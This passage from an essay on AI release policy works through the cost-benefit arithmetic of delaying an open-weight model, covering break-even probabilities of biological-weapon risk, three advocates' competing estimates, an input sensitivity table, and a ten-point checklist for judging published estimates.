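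A multiplier is also crude, because it is accurate only if research benefits rise and fall with paid use. A small model that laboratories run on their own computers may earn hosting companies almost nothing, so even a tenfold multiplier would give a small estimate. Counting the people who are waiting would be better. In the earlier example, a research team that needs the new weights loses $15,000 a month, so 1,000 such teams waiting three months would lose $45 million. That corresponds to a multiplier of about 6 on the low estimate of direct loss and 1.5 on the high one.

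### The break-even probability

The harm avoided depends on whether the model belongs to the class for which Greenblatt estimates $100 billion to $1 trillion of expected harm a year, models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The break-even probability is the chance of belonging to this class at which the harm avoided equals the benefits lost:

chance × yearly harm × 0.25 × share = yearly benefit × 0.25 × share

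If both sides use the same effective delay and attribution share, these cancel, and the break-even probability is the yearly benefit divided by the yearly harm.

| What counts as the benefit | Yearly value | Break-even if harm is $1 trillion | Break-even if harm is $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement cost, low | $0.35 billion | 0.035% | 0.35% |
| Replacement cost, high | $1.23 billion | 0.12% | 1.23% |
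| High replacement cost, multiplier of 10 | $12.3 billion | 1.2% | 12.3% |
| Unrealised savings | $24.8 billion | 2.5% | 24.8% |

With replacement cost alone, the break-even chance lies between 0.035 per cent (1 in 2,900) and 1.23 per cent (1 in 81). The delay does more good than harm if the actual chance is above the break-even. Adding the competition line raises the upper end only to 1.4 per cent. Using the unrealised savings, which would be wrong, would put the break-even at 24.8 per cent.

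On this calculation, the delay is therefore worthwhile for anyone who accepts these harm figures and gives a new open-weight model the same chance, perhaps 35 per cent, that Greenblatt gave OpenAI's o3. Greenblatt might not favour it, because the table leaves out the later AI risks that he thinks open weights reduce. If the true harm is a tenth of his estimate, every break-even in the table is ten times as large.

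The shares and delays on the benefit and harm sides often don't cancel. If the model would be the first of its kind with public weights, withholding it prevents all the added harm for three months, so the harm side should use a share of 100 per cent. If the benefit side still uses 10 to 30 per cent, the break-even falls to between 0.0035 and 0.37 per cent. If an equally dangerous model is already public, the delay prevents none of this harm, so it would not be justified even if the model were certain to be dangerous.

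The break-even also triples, to between 0.1 and 3.7 per cent, if attackers find a substitute after one month and users after three. The developer can reduce the danger by removing virology from the training data. Greenblatt guesses that this might lower the risk by a factor of two or three, which would raise the break-even by the same factor, although an attacker could later train the model on the missing material.

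A delay can also avoid more common harms than rare disasters, such as fraud and cyberattacks. With a multiplier of 1, the gross benefit loss is $11 million to $104 million for three months. If the model would add $44 million to $417 million a year to the damage from fraud and cyberattacks, avoiding that damage for three months would offset the loss even without any risk of a pandemic, provided that the delay prevented the damage instead of postponing it.

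### The same delay according to three advocates

Three imaginary advocates might calculate the figures below for the same six-month delay, each using published numbers or numbers given above.

The safety advocate thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and so counts 10 per cent of half a year's expected harm. The competition advocate counts half a year of unrealised savings. The access advocate starts with half a year of the replacement cost for all open-weight models and multiplies it by ten to account for research and local use.

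| | Safety | Competition | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | Without the delay, dangerous open weights spread; with it, none exist and closed models have strong safeguards | Without the delay, customers move to the best-value open-weight models; with it, none do | Without the delay, open-weight models are available; with it, there are none |
| Population | Everyone whom a pandemic could kill | Buyers of model access | Current users, researchers and people who benefit from their work |
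| Horizon | Six months of risk | Six months of bills | Six months of use, plus the later research it makes possible |
| Rare disasters | Included, at a 10 per cent chance | Left out | Left out |
| Omitted terms | Lost use, research, and help with later AI risks | Sellers' profits, switching costs, good reasons to prefer closed models, misuse | Existing open-weight models, misuse |
| Social cost | −$5 billion to −$50 billion | $12.4 billion | $1.8–6.2 billion |
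| With a three-month delay and a 10–30 per cent share | −$0.25 billion to −$7.5 billion | $11–104 million | $88–923 million |

Two of the advocates change only the delay and the share, and their results fall by a factor of 7 to 20. The competition advocate, in the bottom row, also replaces the unrealised savings with the replacement cost and the competition line, and that result falls by a factor of more than 100.

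These corrections narrow the disagreement. The competition advocate's figure is now too small to decide the matter unless the model is very unlikely to be dangerous. The safety and access advocates still disagree, mostly over the chance of danger and the value of research. If the multiplier is 10, with the replacement cost at the top of its range and the harm at the bottom of its range, the break-even chance of danger is 12.3 per cent. A 10 per cent chance is slightly below that, so the access advocate wins. With the harm at the top of its range, the safety advocate wins easily.

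### Which inputs matter most

The inputs below are in order of how much each changes the part of the estimate it affects. The ranges are partly judgement, so better evidence for one of them would change the order.

| Input | Range | Change in the affected amount | Change in the break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.1–10% | 100 times | None; one compares it with the break-even |
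| Measure of lost use | Replacement cost or unrealised savings | 20–71 times | 20–71 times |
| Yearly harm if the model is dangerous | $100 billion–$1 trillion | 10 times | 10 times |
| Spillover multiplier | 1–10 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Effective delay | 1–6 months | 6 times | None if equal for users and attackers |
| Replacement cost | $0.35–1.23 billion | 3.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Attribution share | 10–30% | 3 times | None if equal for benefits and harms |
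| Size of the 2025 market | $12.5–35.1 billion | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Competition | Included or left out | 13–25% | 13–25% |
| Discount rate | 5–35% a year | About 4% | None if equal for benefits and harms |

The choice between replacement cost and unrealised savings is the easiest to settle, because the savings are the answer to a different question. The chance that the model is dangerous is the hardest to settle, and it alone can reverse the conclusion. A better estimate of the market's size would make the dollar figures more accurate but would rarely change the conclusion.

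The discount rate hardly matters because the lost use falls within three months. It would matter more if the delay held back research for years, or if it postponed harm instead of preventing it.

### A checklist for published estimates

1. **What would have happened without the delay?** A good estimate gives the date on which the developer could have published, and states whether people had hosted access in the meantime. It also makes clear whether one developer waits, all of them do, or open-weight models disappear.

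2. **How long does each group really wait?** Six months on the calendar may be three months for a company and no time at all for a criminal group. Commey recommends estimating, for every group, the chance of having the capability by a stated date with and without the release.

3. **Does the total include transfers?** An estimate for one country or for buyers alone may count them, but should say so.

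4. **Do benefits and harms get the same treatment?** Someone who credits a model with only 10 per cent of the benefits because rivals exist needs a reason to credit it with all of the harm. Being the first dangerous open-weight model is a good reason.

5. **Which numbers did somebody measure?** *The Inference Bottleneck* openly describes its welfare loss per user as a judgement and its totals as orders of magnitude. Other estimates mix guesses with data and report the result to three digits. When an author tests many combinations of inputs, it is worth checking who chose the ranges.

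6. **How does the estimate treat rare disasters?** The chance, the number of deaths and the value of preventing each one should appear separately, so that readers can change them. Leaving disasters out amounts to setting the chance at zero.

7. **What is missing, and whom does the omission help?** The replacement cost leaves out people who run models on their own computers, which makes a delay look cheap. It also leaves out misuse, which makes a delay look expensive.

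8. **Which year do the prices and market shares describe?** Figures from the summer of 2025 predate the rise of open-weight models to half or more of the tokens on some services.

9. **Who paid for the estimate, and who gains from it?** A sponsored article, Meta's *New research*, promotes findings by the Linux Foundation on the benefits of open-source AI, and states that Meta commissioned them. Frank Nagle, who helped to produce the $24.8 billion figure, also works for the Linux Foundation. Neither fact makes the numbers wrong, and developers of closed models have interests of their own. As Commey points out, a company can also profit from releasing a model too freely, to weaken a competitor's product while other people bear the damage.

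10. **What would change the conclusion?** Commey suggests that developers decide in advance what should make them reconsider. A new foreign model, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users have removed the safeguards, or defenders' failure to deploy promised protections could each make last month's estimate wrong.
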